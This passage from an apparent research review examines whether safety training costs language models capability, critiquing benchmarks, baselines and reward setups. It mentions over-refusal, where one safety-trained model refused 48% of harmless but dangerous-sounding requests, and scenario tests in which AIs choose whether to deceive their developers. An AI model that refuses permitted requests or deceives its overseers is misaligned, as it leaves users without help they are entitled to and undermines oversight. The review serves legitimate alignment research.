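Few researchers vary the constraint alone. More often, they test a model before and after a whole alignment stage, which combines a KL penalty or similar limit with new data, practice at following instructions and examples of safe behavior. This comparison measures the alignment tax, or loss of capability, that a developer would see in practice. Some studies have found a loss and others a gain.

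### The first measurements, 2021 and 2022

Askell and colleagues first tested a prompt without further training. They put 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant, totaling 4,600 words, before each question given to models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On HumanEval, where a model writes short Python functions and a program runs them, the prompt lowered the scores of small models and barely changed those of large ones. Other language tests showed the same pattern. The researchers presumed that the prompt confused the small models. Forgetting cannot explain the lower scores, because the prompt did not change the models' weights.

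They then used context distillation to build the prompt into the weights. This method trains a model without the prompt to match the probabilities of a model that has it. The training loss is the KL divergence between the two, so the prompted model acts as a mildly aligned reference.

A few months later the same company used distilled models as the starting point for RLHF. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of seven sizes on crowdworkers' judgements of which answers were more helpful or more harmful. They compared the trained models with the raw pretrained ones on seven question sets, including MMLU, HellaSwag (which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage) and TriviaQA.

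Models below about 10 billion parameters lost accuracy. The 13-billion and 52-billion models became more accurate when the prompt contained only the question, and stayed level when it also contained worked examples. TriviaQA was the only test on which the large models did not improve. Bai and colleagues called the gains an "alignment bonus".

RLHF also raised the HumanEval scores of large models that had already learned to code, although the human feedback contained almost no code. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the researchers tried ten combinations of sampling settings and kept the best one for each version. The RLHF version scored higher whether the models had one attempt per problem or 100. But with a couple of code examples in its prompt, the original code model did slightly better than the RLHF version. RLHF therefore made existing skill easier to use, with little sign that it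 added new skill.

At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues found the reverse pattern. The table gives the change from GPT-3, in points, when the prompt included worked examples. "Mixed" means that training alternated RLHF updates with updates on GPT-3's pretraining text.

| Test | RLHF, 1.3B | RLHF, 6B | RLHF, 175B | Mixed, 1.3B | Mixed, 6B | Mixed, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading) | −10.8 | −10.0 | −17.8 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
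| DROP (reading) | −3.8 | −3.0 | −7.5 | −1.5 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| French to English | −9.7 | −5.5 | −13.4 | −3.7 | −1.9 | −3.2 |
| HellaSwag | −2.0 | −0.6 | −3.2 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +2.9 |

RLHF alone hurt the largest model the most on all four tests. Mixing in pretraining text removed most of the damage and barely changed how much people liked the answers, though it doubled the training time. On HellaSwag, the models trained with this mix beat GPT-3 at every size. That is a negative alignment tax relative to the pretrained model, but GPT-3 had not been trained on an equivalent amount of extra text. Training GPT-3 further on the same text would show whether RLHF contributed to the gain.

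Worked examples in the prompt also make the mixed model look better. Without them, its DROP score at 175 billion parameters was 15.2, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. Part of that gap may come from style, because the test rewards overlap with a short correct answer, so a chatty reply scores badly even when it is right.

The same training made the largest model much more truthful. On TruthfulQA, with an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, its share of true answers rose from 28% to 71%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's share fell from 31% to 30%.

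### Safety training for reasoning models

By 2025, many developers were training models to write long chains of reasoning, and this training tended to weaken refusals. One research group fine-tuned such models on SafeChain, a set of harmful requests answered with long, careful reasoning, and reported that some reasoning scores went up. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this finding in *Safety Tax*.

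They fine-tuned three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. One version used SafeChain, and the other used DirectRefusal, a dataset they made in which every request gets the same short thought and then a refusal. Training used no KL penalty and no general data, so these runs are unconstrained. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The harm columns give the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully, as judged by a classifier.

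| Model | GPQA, before | GPQA, SafeChain | GPQA, DirectRefusal | Harm, before | Harm, SafeChain | Harm, DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 | 51.5 | 35.4 | 60.4 | 30.8 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 50.7 | 42.1 | 6.3 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 | 41.4 | 34.9 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 1.2 |

All six runs lost accuracy. The smallest loss, for the DeepSeek model with SafeChain, was two questions out of 198 and could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues suspected that this loss was small because the SafeChain answers, written by a closely related model, resembled the DeepSeek model's own. LIMO lost eight points with SafeChain and became no safer.

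DirectRefusal did much more damage, lowering s1.1-32B's average score over GPQA and two maths tests from 63.4 to 32.5, below the 40.8 its parent model had scored before any reasoning training. A model trained repeatedly on one stock thought may stop reasoning at length. Fine-tuning on harmless questions with the same stock thought would test this. Short reasoning alone may not be the problem, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning in the safety examples gave a better trade-off.

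The study also makes the opposite comparison, showing whether safety improves as ability rises. The parent model scored 40.4 on GPQA and answered 16.7% of the harmful prompts. Its three reasoning descendants, from lowest to highest GPQA score, answered 29.5%, 50.7% and 60.4%. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* concludes that recent work does not support the hope that better reasoning would make models behave better. Three models is a small sample, and each may have become less safe because reasoning training overwrote its refusals. Still, if competence and safety strengthened each other by default, the more capable models should have answered fewer harmful prompts.

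### Stories about well-behaved AI in the pretraining data

*Alignment Pretraining* moved part of safety training, which normally comes last, to the beginning. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, about 1% of the text was invented documents in which an AI faces a tempting choice, such as whether to deceive its developers, and behaves well.

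In the alignment test, each model chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. The added documents cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on scenarios that no document had covered. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Afterwards, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the added documents.

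The loss of 2–4 points in average ability hides large differences between tests. These are percentages after post-training, and the average covers seven tests.

| When the documents were added | MMLU | ARC Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 49 |
| Throughout pretraining | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| In the last tenth of pretraining | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 47 |
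| In a short extra stage at the end | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 47 |

PIQA offers two answers to each question, so guessing scores 50%. The ordinary model scored 16 points above that, and the model that saw the documents throughout training lost 11 of those points. MMLU scores fell by six points in both late versions, though the researchers describe them as largely unchanged. Adding the documents late lowered scores by about half as much on average as including them throughout, and it kept most of the safety benefit. The training runs were not repeated, so some of these differences could be ordinary variation between runs.

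No reference model constrained the pretraining, so the result isn't evidence about the effect of closeness. It could still be evidence about alignment, because the researchers also trained a model on the same quantity of invented documents about AIs that misbehave. If that model lost as much on PIQA and ARC Easy, the cause would be the invented text in general and not the AI behavior described in it. However, their main table of abilities doesn't include that model.

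### Removing the part of an update that does damage

A KL penalty shrinks every change to a model, useful or not. Gradient projection is more selective. At each training step, the gradient gives the direction to move the weights to improve safety, and the method removes the part of that movement that would affect other abilities.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, do this in three steps:

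1. Compute gradients on a few hundred general examples, some about helpfulness and some about truthfulness.
2. Turn these into perpendicular directions of length 1, called u₁, u₂ and so on, and refresh them every few steps.
3. Replace the safety gradient g with g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂, where g·u measures how far g points along u.

To a first approximation, the remaining step doesn't affect the model's performance on the general examples. The approximation holds only for small steps, so the directions need to be recomputed. When the researchers computed them only once, the method no longer protected performance on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

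They trained two instruction-tuned models, one Llama and one Qwen, on 10,000 safety examples, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO or both in sequence. The next table gives one average for the four safety tests and another for the six other tests. "Merged" means that the trained model's weights were averaged with the original model's. Before this training, the Llama model averaged 62.7 on safety and the Qwen model averaged 55.8.

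| Model and training | Safety, plain | Safety, merged | Safety, projected | Ability, original | Ability, plain | Ability, merged | Ability, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 79.8 | 69.9 | 80.1 | 49.3 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 72.9 | 70.2 | 73.8 | 49.3 | 40.4 | 48.5 | 49.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 79.7 | 72.7 | 80.0 | 49.3 | 43.1 | 48.2 | 47.9 |
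| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 85.4 | 73.6 | 83.1 | 56.9 | 53.7 | 55.5 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 72.6 | 63.3 | 78.9 | 56.9 | 55.3 | 56.2 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both | 88.4 | 77.6 | 87.8 | 56.9 | 51.8 | 54.5 | 55.0 |

Projection produced more capable models than plain training in all six cases, with little or no loss of safety. These models were still slightly less capable than the original. The tax is therefore negative relative to plain training and slightly positive relative to the original model, as in many of the experiments with penalties and averaging. Merging preserved about as much ability as projection but lost between 4 and 16 points of safety, because here the original was the less safe of the two models being merged.

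The study's headline figure is an average gain, which projection raised from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen trained with both methods. This average is misleading because it combines the percentage changes on all the safety and ability tests, so tests with tiny starting scores dominate it. SimpleQA accuracy rose from 0.53% to 3.03%, which accounts for 7.5 points of the 8.8-point increase. Sun, Zhang and colleagues themselves advise reading the individual scores.

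Their projection also removes any overlap between safety and ability, whether that overlap is harmful or helpful. If safety and ability shared structure in the way a causal negative tax requires, this method would remove the benefit.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided version that removes the overlap only when it is harmful. Suppose the safety gradient has length 1 and there is only one ability gradient. The table shows the improvement in safety and then in ability for a small step, in units of the step size.

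| Angle between the gradients | Plain step | Two-sided projection | One-sided projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° (helpful overlap) | 1, +0.5 | 0.75, 0 | 1, +0.5 |
| 120° (harmful overlap) | 1, −0.5 | 0.75, 0 | 0.75, 0 |

SAVeR² trains reasoning models by reinforcement learning. Another language model grades four things: whether the reasoning checks for danger, whether the output is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the refusal offers useful advice. The training also includes maths, coding and general problems with checkable answers. The averages over eight safety scores and five ability tests are below.

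| Starting model | Safety, before | Safety, after | Ability, before | Ability, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60.8 | 94.3 | 73.3 | 73.8 |

The published safety average for the untrained 14B model is 65.80, but the model's eight scores average 60.8. The researchers also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its score on a test of safe reasoning rose from 47.1 to 78.4, and its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

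Safety improved greatly, while ability barely changed. The two gains in ability are too small to count as negative taxes. The 14B model solved one more AIME problem out of 30 and lost three points on MMLU. The 1.5B model's gain came from one more AIME problem and 11 more HumanEval problems out of 164, while its scores on MATH-500 and MMLU fell.

The training also made the model refuse more harmless requests, an effect the ability tests did not measure. The 7B model in the table appears to be the version trained without harmless requests that sound dangerous, since the safety scores match. That version refused 48% of such requests, compared with 5% for the original model. Including them in the training cut the figure to 22%, with slightly lower safety. If helpfulness counts as part of competence, this is a substantial loss.

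Sun, Liu and colleagues define the safety tax so that it cannot fall below zero, even when reasoning improves.

### Ingredients that arrive together

Comparing scores from before and after training cannot show which part of the training caused a change, but some of these studies include extra runs that leave out one part.

The KL penalty explains little of the bonus that Bai and colleagues found. They set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.001, and the divergence from the starting model usually stayed below 100, so the penalty rarely exceeded 0.1 units of reward. On their reward scale, people would prefer an answer that scores 0.1 higher than another 52.5% of the time. They thought the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

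Ouyang and colleagues tested the penalty more directly in their 1.3-billion-parameter model and found it a poor substitute for training on pretraining text. Without that text in the mix, they raised the penalty coefficient β to 2, a hundred times its usual value. Performance on SQuAD and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. Most of this sweep used raw GPT-3 as the reference, and the fine-tuned starting model gave similar results.

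When pretraining text was mixed into training, human ratings were best with a penalty weight β of 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. A light penalty therefore produced a better-liked model than no penalty, but ratings measure helpfulness more than ability, and protection from an imperfect reward model would explain the advantage.

Extra data matters in SAVeR² too. When Sun, Liu and colleagues removed the maths, coding and general problems from the 7B model's training, it scored 30.1 on the coding test LiveCodeBench, compared with 33.7 with the full method and 39.8 before any training. The paper has no run on those problems alone, with no safety training. The 1.5B model might have gained more than 1.5 points that way, in which case the safety part of its training would have had a positive tax.

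Removing only the projection lowered the 7B model's MATH-500 score from 93.1 to 90.6 and its safe reasoning score from 78.0 to 68.7. The drop in safety is surprising because projection discards part of the safety gradient and should, if anything, slow safety learning. A model that reasons better may be better at noticing that a request is dangerous, but one pair of runs is thin evidence for this.

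The effect of safety content is the hardest to isolate, and Bai and colleagues came closest. They trained some models for helpfulness alone and others for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers judging only helpfulness preferred the models trained for helpfulness alone. Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted in the reward models. One trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse was also true. Part of the conflict came from the data, because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two answers, which taught the models what to avoid but not how to handle a harmful request well.

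The published benchmark averages cover only the models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Scores for the helpfulness-only models on the same tests would show whether harmlessness training increased or reduced the bonus. The crowdworkers' ratings suggest that it reduced the bonus, so the bonus more likely comes from helpfulness training.

### Do larger models turn the tax into a bonus?

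Bai and colleagues concluded that RLHF makes small models less capable and large ones more capable, and warned that safety research on small models alone could be misleading. They had a plausible explanation, because earlier work had found that larger models forget less when they learn something new.

The paper's own caveats weaken the case. Nearly all the human feedback was on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so it suited large models better than small ones, and training the small ones was less stable. The multiple-choice format also tended to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores.

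The InstructGPT results contradict the claim. On HellaSwag, RLHF helped Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model but hurt OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model until OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the RLHF training.

The newer studies allow a better test because they apply the same safety training to several sizes of one model family. The table shows the change in average ability from the starting model. The first three rows are for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, averaged over four tests. The other rows are for DeepSeek's distilled models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, averaged over five tests. STAR-1 is a supervised fine-tuning dataset of safety examples with reasoning, and Alpha-Align is a reinforcement learning method.

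| Training | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −2.1 | −1.7 | −2.9 |
| DPO | −1.7 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| SFT with projection | +0.7 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| STAR-1 | −2.5 | −4.0 | −4.6 |
| Alpha-Align | −2.0 | −5.5 | −9.0 |
| GRPO with a single safety reward | −1.7 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| SAVeR² | +1.5 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

No row moves steadily from a loss to a gain. Two of the methods lower scores more as the models grow, and the smallest models show the clearest gains. Many of the differences are within the noise. For example, Sun, Zhang and colleagues report two different scores, 89.97 and 87.07, for what seems to be the same 7B model on the same test.

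Model sizes are not directly comparable with those of 2022. A modern 7B model contains far more knowledge than a 7B model did then, so its parameter count is a poor guide to which side of the old threshold it should fall on. But the 32-billion-parameter models in *Safety Tax* lost up to 23 points on GPQA, and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 lost about one point on MMLU even with a method designed to prevent losses.

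The models' different starting points probably explain more than their sizes do. Bai and colleagues compared their models with raw pretrained ones, which often don't give the kind of answer a bare question calls for. A large model has more knowledge for instruction training to bring out, so it gains more. The models in the newer studies had already learned to follow instructions, so safety training could not give them that benefit again.

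## Checks on the benchmarks and baselines

Adding worked examples to the test prompt removed the bonus that Bai and colleagues found. Researchers who audit reinforcement learning have since documented several ways a test can create a gain, and some of these effects are larger than most of the gains from staying close to a reference.

### Comparison models with the wrong prompt

A chat template uses markers to show a model where the user's message ends and its answer should begin. Developers train chat models on text with these markers, but a pretrained model may have seen few of them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several models with and without the template on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

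| Model | With template | Without template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | 40.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pretrained | 50.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 82.2% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.8% | 43.6% |

With the template, instruction training appears to give Qwen2.5-7B a negative tax of 32.2 points. Without it, the figure is 5.2 points.

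Worked examples in the prompt do not always bring out a model's best score. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, averaged Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on five maths tests. The model got 38.2% with no template, 26.5% with Qwen's own template and 23.8% with four worked examples. Llama and DeepSeek models, by contrast, were more likely to answer the question when they had a template. A fair comparison therefore requires searching for the best prompt for each model.

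Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning against official or standardized results. Most of the papers understated these scores, and in several cases the trained model scored below the properly tested starting model. One paper reported a score of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, while a standardized test gave 64.3%.

A commenter on *incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent llm*, the essay's forum version, pointed out that a better test setup might also raise the trained models' scores by 15 points. The essay's writers agreed that retesting every model would be ideal, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained models were not available. Their comparison therefore shows that the evidence for these gains was weak, but it doesn't show that there were no gains.

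Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested trained models with suitable prompts and sampling settings for each. The developers of Open-RS had reported gains of 10–15% for their three small maths models. In the new tests, the three scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for their starting model, and these differences are well within the noise.

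Other gains survived the checks. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, scored 37.0% on AIME 2024 and 30.3% on the 2025 problems, up from 22.3% on the latter. Reinforcement learning also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from the corrected baseline of 64.3% to as much as 79.4%, although Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%.

### Learning where to put the answer

A scoring program has to find the model's answer before checking it. Many programs look for a box, which maths models learn to put around their final answer with a typesetting command. If a model writes "The correct answer is B" without a box, a strict program marks it wrong.

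*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much answer format affects the scores of models trained by reinforcement learning on maths and then tested on general multiple-choice questions. Lyu scored the same stored answers twice, first with programs copied from public code and then with one that accepts a clearly stated answer with or without a box. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain from training fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so answer format accounted for 82% of the gain. When other language models read the answers in place of Lyu's program, the share was 77%.

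Of the answers that Lyu's program could read, 27% from the starting models and 58% from the trained models included a box. On free-answer maths problems, both kinds of model used a box at least 96% of the time, and the format gain was close to zero for programs that read only the box. The gain was also almost zero for one pair of 32-billion-parameter models, so the 82% correction does not apply to every result.

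A constraint can produce a format gain too, if merging or a penalty preserves an answer format that free training would have changed.

Willingness to guess has a similar effect. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that training can turn abstentions into confident answers. If a model declines to answer 20% of the questions on a four-choice test with no penalty for wrong answers, guessing at random instead would raise its score by about five percentage points. Training a model to admit uncertainty would therefore look like an alignment tax on such a test, even if the model lost no knowledge.

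### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that contained little or no information about which answers were right. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What training rewarded | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
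| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, but they rarely helped Llama or OLMo models. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, none of the four substitute rewards raised scores by more than 4.5 points.

The model's existing habit of writing Python code explains part of the gain. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run it. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in ordinary language. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If each kind of answer had kept its original accuracy, this change alone would have raised the score to 59.5%, accounting for almost half of the 21.4-point gain. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's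 solve this using Python," its score rose by 15 points.

Shao and colleagues attribute the drift under random rewards to clipping, the limit that GRPO puts on each update. Clipping creates a net upward push on a token's probability when random updates have lowered it by more than 20%, and a net downward push when they have raised it by more than 20%. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't rise by 20%, so only the upward push applies. Tokens the model already favors therefore become more likely. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same drift in a much simpler problem with two equally good options. GRPO moved toward whichever option was more likely at the start, while the standard algorithm REINFORCE did not.

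Wu and colleagues argue that the favored behavior on MATH-500 is remembering the answers. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model completed any from a newer set of problems. When the researchers then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards led to steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the effect to memorization.

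The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the question open. It cites a third account, in which the clipping bias is too weak to matter and strong models from other families can also gain from random rewards. The clipping and memorization explanations are compatible, since clipping could strengthen a habit of recalling answers as easily as a habit of writing code.

These results cast doubt on the maths gain reported by Cho and colleagues, whose GRPO run made Qwen2.5-Math-7B safer and raised its MATH-500 score from 63.6 to 80.2. Shao and colleagues trained the same model with random rewards, and it scored 70.8. The test setups differ, but up to seven of the 16.6 points could have come from training that taught the model nothing about maths. A control run with random rewards would also show whether the safety improvement depended on correct rewards.

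### Judges that prefer longer answers

Automatic judges are also biased toward longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues compared a GPT-4 model's standard answers with those it gave when told to be brief or detailed. Its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending only on the instruction.

They corrected for this with a logistic regression. It predicts the log-odds that the judge will prefer an answer, based on the model's quality, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of the prompt. Setting the length term to zero then estimates the win rate for answers of equal length. For example, a 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. If 0.50 of that comes from length, the corrected log-odds are −0.09, or a win rate of about 48%. With the correction, the range for the GPT-4 model shrank to 41.9–51.6%, and the rankings' correlation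 with those from human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The correction could remove some credit for real quality, because a longer answer may be better if the extra length includes a necessary step. It also doesn't adjust for other aspects of style, such as confident phrasing or tidy lists.

Length bias can hide a real negative tax or make one appear where there is none. RLHF often makes answers longer, so if a KL penalty keeps them short, a judge that isn't corrected for length will favor the unconstrained model. For small differences, such as the win rates from layer averaging, the bias favors whichever model wrote longer answers.

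### Safety tests that measure ability

The safety score can be misleading too. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that many safety benchmarks were highly correlated with general capability across dozens of chat models. A more capable model would score better on such a benchmark even if its developers had done nothing to make it safer.

Suppose a safety score equals 0.8 times a model's capability plus 0.6 times its inclination to behave well, where all three are measured in standard deviations and capability and inclination are independent. The correlation between safety score and capability is then 0.8. Training that raises capability by one standard deviation and leaves inclination unchanged raises the safety score by 0.8. The researchers would see safety and capability improve together and might conclude that the two share structure. To isolate the change in inclination, they would have to subtract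 the 0.8 predicted by the capability gain, which leaves zero in this example.

The same problem affects the choice of reference. If developers pick the model with the highest safety score as their aligned reference, they may be picking the most capable one. A gain from staying close to it would then be weak evidence about the effects of alignment.

Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests do not always reward capability. Across the four related models in *Safety Tax*, the rate of harmful answers rose with science scores, with a correlation of 0.98. *Safetywashing* notes that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, since the test may not measure safety at all. A more recent survey, *EvalSafetyGap*, recommends reporting capability, safe behavior and governance separately instead of in a single score.

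### Choosing the best setting on a noisy test

Even a fair test can show a false gain if researchers use it to choose between many versions of a method. Suppose that a KL penalty has no effect on ability and researchers try nine strengths on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. When Hochlehnert and colleagues repeatedly tested one small model on AIME 2024, its scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If the nine scores vary independently by this amount around the baseline's true score, the highest will be 1.49 standard deviations above it on average, and the best penalty will appear to add 7.1 points.

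| Settings tried | Expected false gain, one test each | Expected false gain, ten tests each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| 14 | 8.2 | 2.6 |

The same calculation applies to averaging a model with its starting point in nine different proportions. The false gain is smaller here because neighboring mixtures tend to make the same mistakes. If every pair of scores, including the baseline's, has a correlation of 0.5, the false gain falls from 7.1 points to 5.0.

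A separate validation set removes this bias. The researchers choose the penalty with the highest validation score, then test only the model trained with that penalty on new questions, where its expected gain from luck is zero. Retesting it on the same 30 problems would be less effective, because the model might happen to suit those problems. The researchers also need to tune the baseline as much, including choosing when to stop training. Farn and colleagues chose their merging proportions on validation data, so selection cannot explain their gains.

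Scores remain noisy after validation. The difference between two single AIME scores has a standard deviation of 4.8 × √2, or 6.8 points. Averaging ten tests of each model reduces it to 2.1. These figures cover only the randomness in generating answers, and retraining the model would add more. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

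### Gains that remain, and whether elicitation counts

Some gains held up in the audits. DeepScaleR's improvement persisted on newer problems and over ten tests, and a smaller gain remained after Lyu corrected for answer format. Shah and colleagues averaged their KL estimator results over three seeds and included science questions outside the training material. Comparing a constrained model with its unconstrained baseline also avoids one of the main problems, a badly prompted starting model, because both models have had the same training, usually with the same prompt.

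When held-out questions come from the same collection as the training problems, they are a weaker check than a different kind of task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that training on a benchmark's training questions gave nearly the same score as training on its test questions.

A broader reply is that bringing out an ability reliably is itself a form of competence. Most users won't try several templates or tell a model to solve geometry in Python, so a model that does well without such help is more useful to them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) similarly argues that random rewards can make a model's existing behavior more usable.

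This is a good reason to count elicitation as a practical gain, provided the comparison includes the simplest alternative. If a one-sentence prompt adds 15 points, training should get credit only for gains beyond those 15. Elicitation is much weaker evidence for shared structure, because when random rewards or a new prompt bring out the same ability, the gain does not depend on the model having become safer or on the reference having been aligned.

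### A checklist for a claimed gain

A gain from staying close to an aligned reference should pass these checks before anyone treats it as real:

1. The researchers report scores for the reference and the unconstrained baseline as well as for the constrained model.
2. Each model gets the prompt, template, sampling settings and answer length that suit it best.
3. The gain remains when a second scoring program reads the same stored answers and accepts any clearly stated answer.
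4. The researchers choose all settings on separate validation questions and tune the baseline, including its stopping point, as thoroughly as the constrained model.
5. The gain is larger than the variation between repeated training runs and repeated tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten test runs for small benchmarks.
6. It also appears in another model family and on questions written after the models' training data.
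7. A control run with random or format-only rewards does not reproduce it, where the method uses rewards. *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls.
8. If a judge decides the score, the gain holds for answers of equal length and with a different judge.
9. If the claim is that safety and ability rose together, the safety score rose by more than the gain in ability would predict.

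## Studies of weights and activations shared by safety and competence

Benchmark scores can show that safety and ability rose together, but not that both depend on the same internal features. To test for shared features directly, researchers have to look at a model's weights or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text).

The strongest case for shared structure is that some character traits tend to occur together in the many kinds of writer a model learns to imitate during pretraining. For example, an accountant who checks every sum is probably less likely to help with a fraud. If a model stores such traits together, training it to behave well might also make it more careful and accurate.

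*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern that fits this idea. The researchers recorded the activations of three open models playing 275 roles and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In Gemma 2 27B, engineers, analysts and researchers were at one end, and tricksters, bards and prophets were at the other. The model's default assistant persona was near the professional end. The main directions were nearly the same in the pretrained version of Gemma, so the pattern probably comes from pretraining text.

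*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yan and colleagues, who switched off neurons involved in both reasoning and safety. The model then reasoned and behaved worse. This isn't enough to show a negative alignment tax, which requires that strengthening safety also strengthens competence. Damaging a shared part can harm two functions even if improving one does nothing for the other.

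### The main directions of an alignment update

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether alignment training changes a part of the weights that only safety uses. They studied two Llama models and three Qwen2.5 models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, in four steps:

1. Subtract the pretrained model's weights from the aligned model's. The difference is the alignment update.
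2. Split each matrix in the update into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the change each one accounts for. This is a standard calculation called singular value decomposition.
3. Fine-tune the aligned model on 20,000 maths problems or on 4,000 harmful answers.
4. Keep only the part of this new change that lies along the top-ranked directions, add it to the aligned model and test the result.

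They kept only the part of the new change Δ given by U × Uᵀ × Δ, where the columns of the matrix U are the chosen directions. As a control, they repeated the last step with directions picked at random from the same decomposition. Both versions kept the same proportion of the new change, measured by its squared size.

The next table shows how much of each training effect remained when they kept half of the directions. For example, full maths training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's GSM8K score from 47% to 61%, while the top half of the directions raised it to 55%, which is 57% of the gain. GPT-4o-mini rated the harmfulness of answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, and the table shows how much of the increase in this rating remained.

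| Model | Maths gain, top directions | Maths gain, random directions | Harm increase, top directions | Harm increase, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 0% | 44% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52% | 43% | 56% | 45% |
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 21% |

The top directions made both maths training and harmful training more effective. The paper's abstract describes them as amplifying both safe and useful behavior, but the experiment amplified harmful behavior rather than safe behavior. The result shows that the model's behavior is sensitive to these directions, but it doesn't imply that a safer model would be better at maths.

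In four of the five models that Ponkshe and colleagues tested, choosing the top directions over random ones helped harmful training more than maths training. These directions may therefore have some special connection to safety, although Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that they carry no information specific to it. The comparison is rough because the published maths scores are rounded to whole percentage points.

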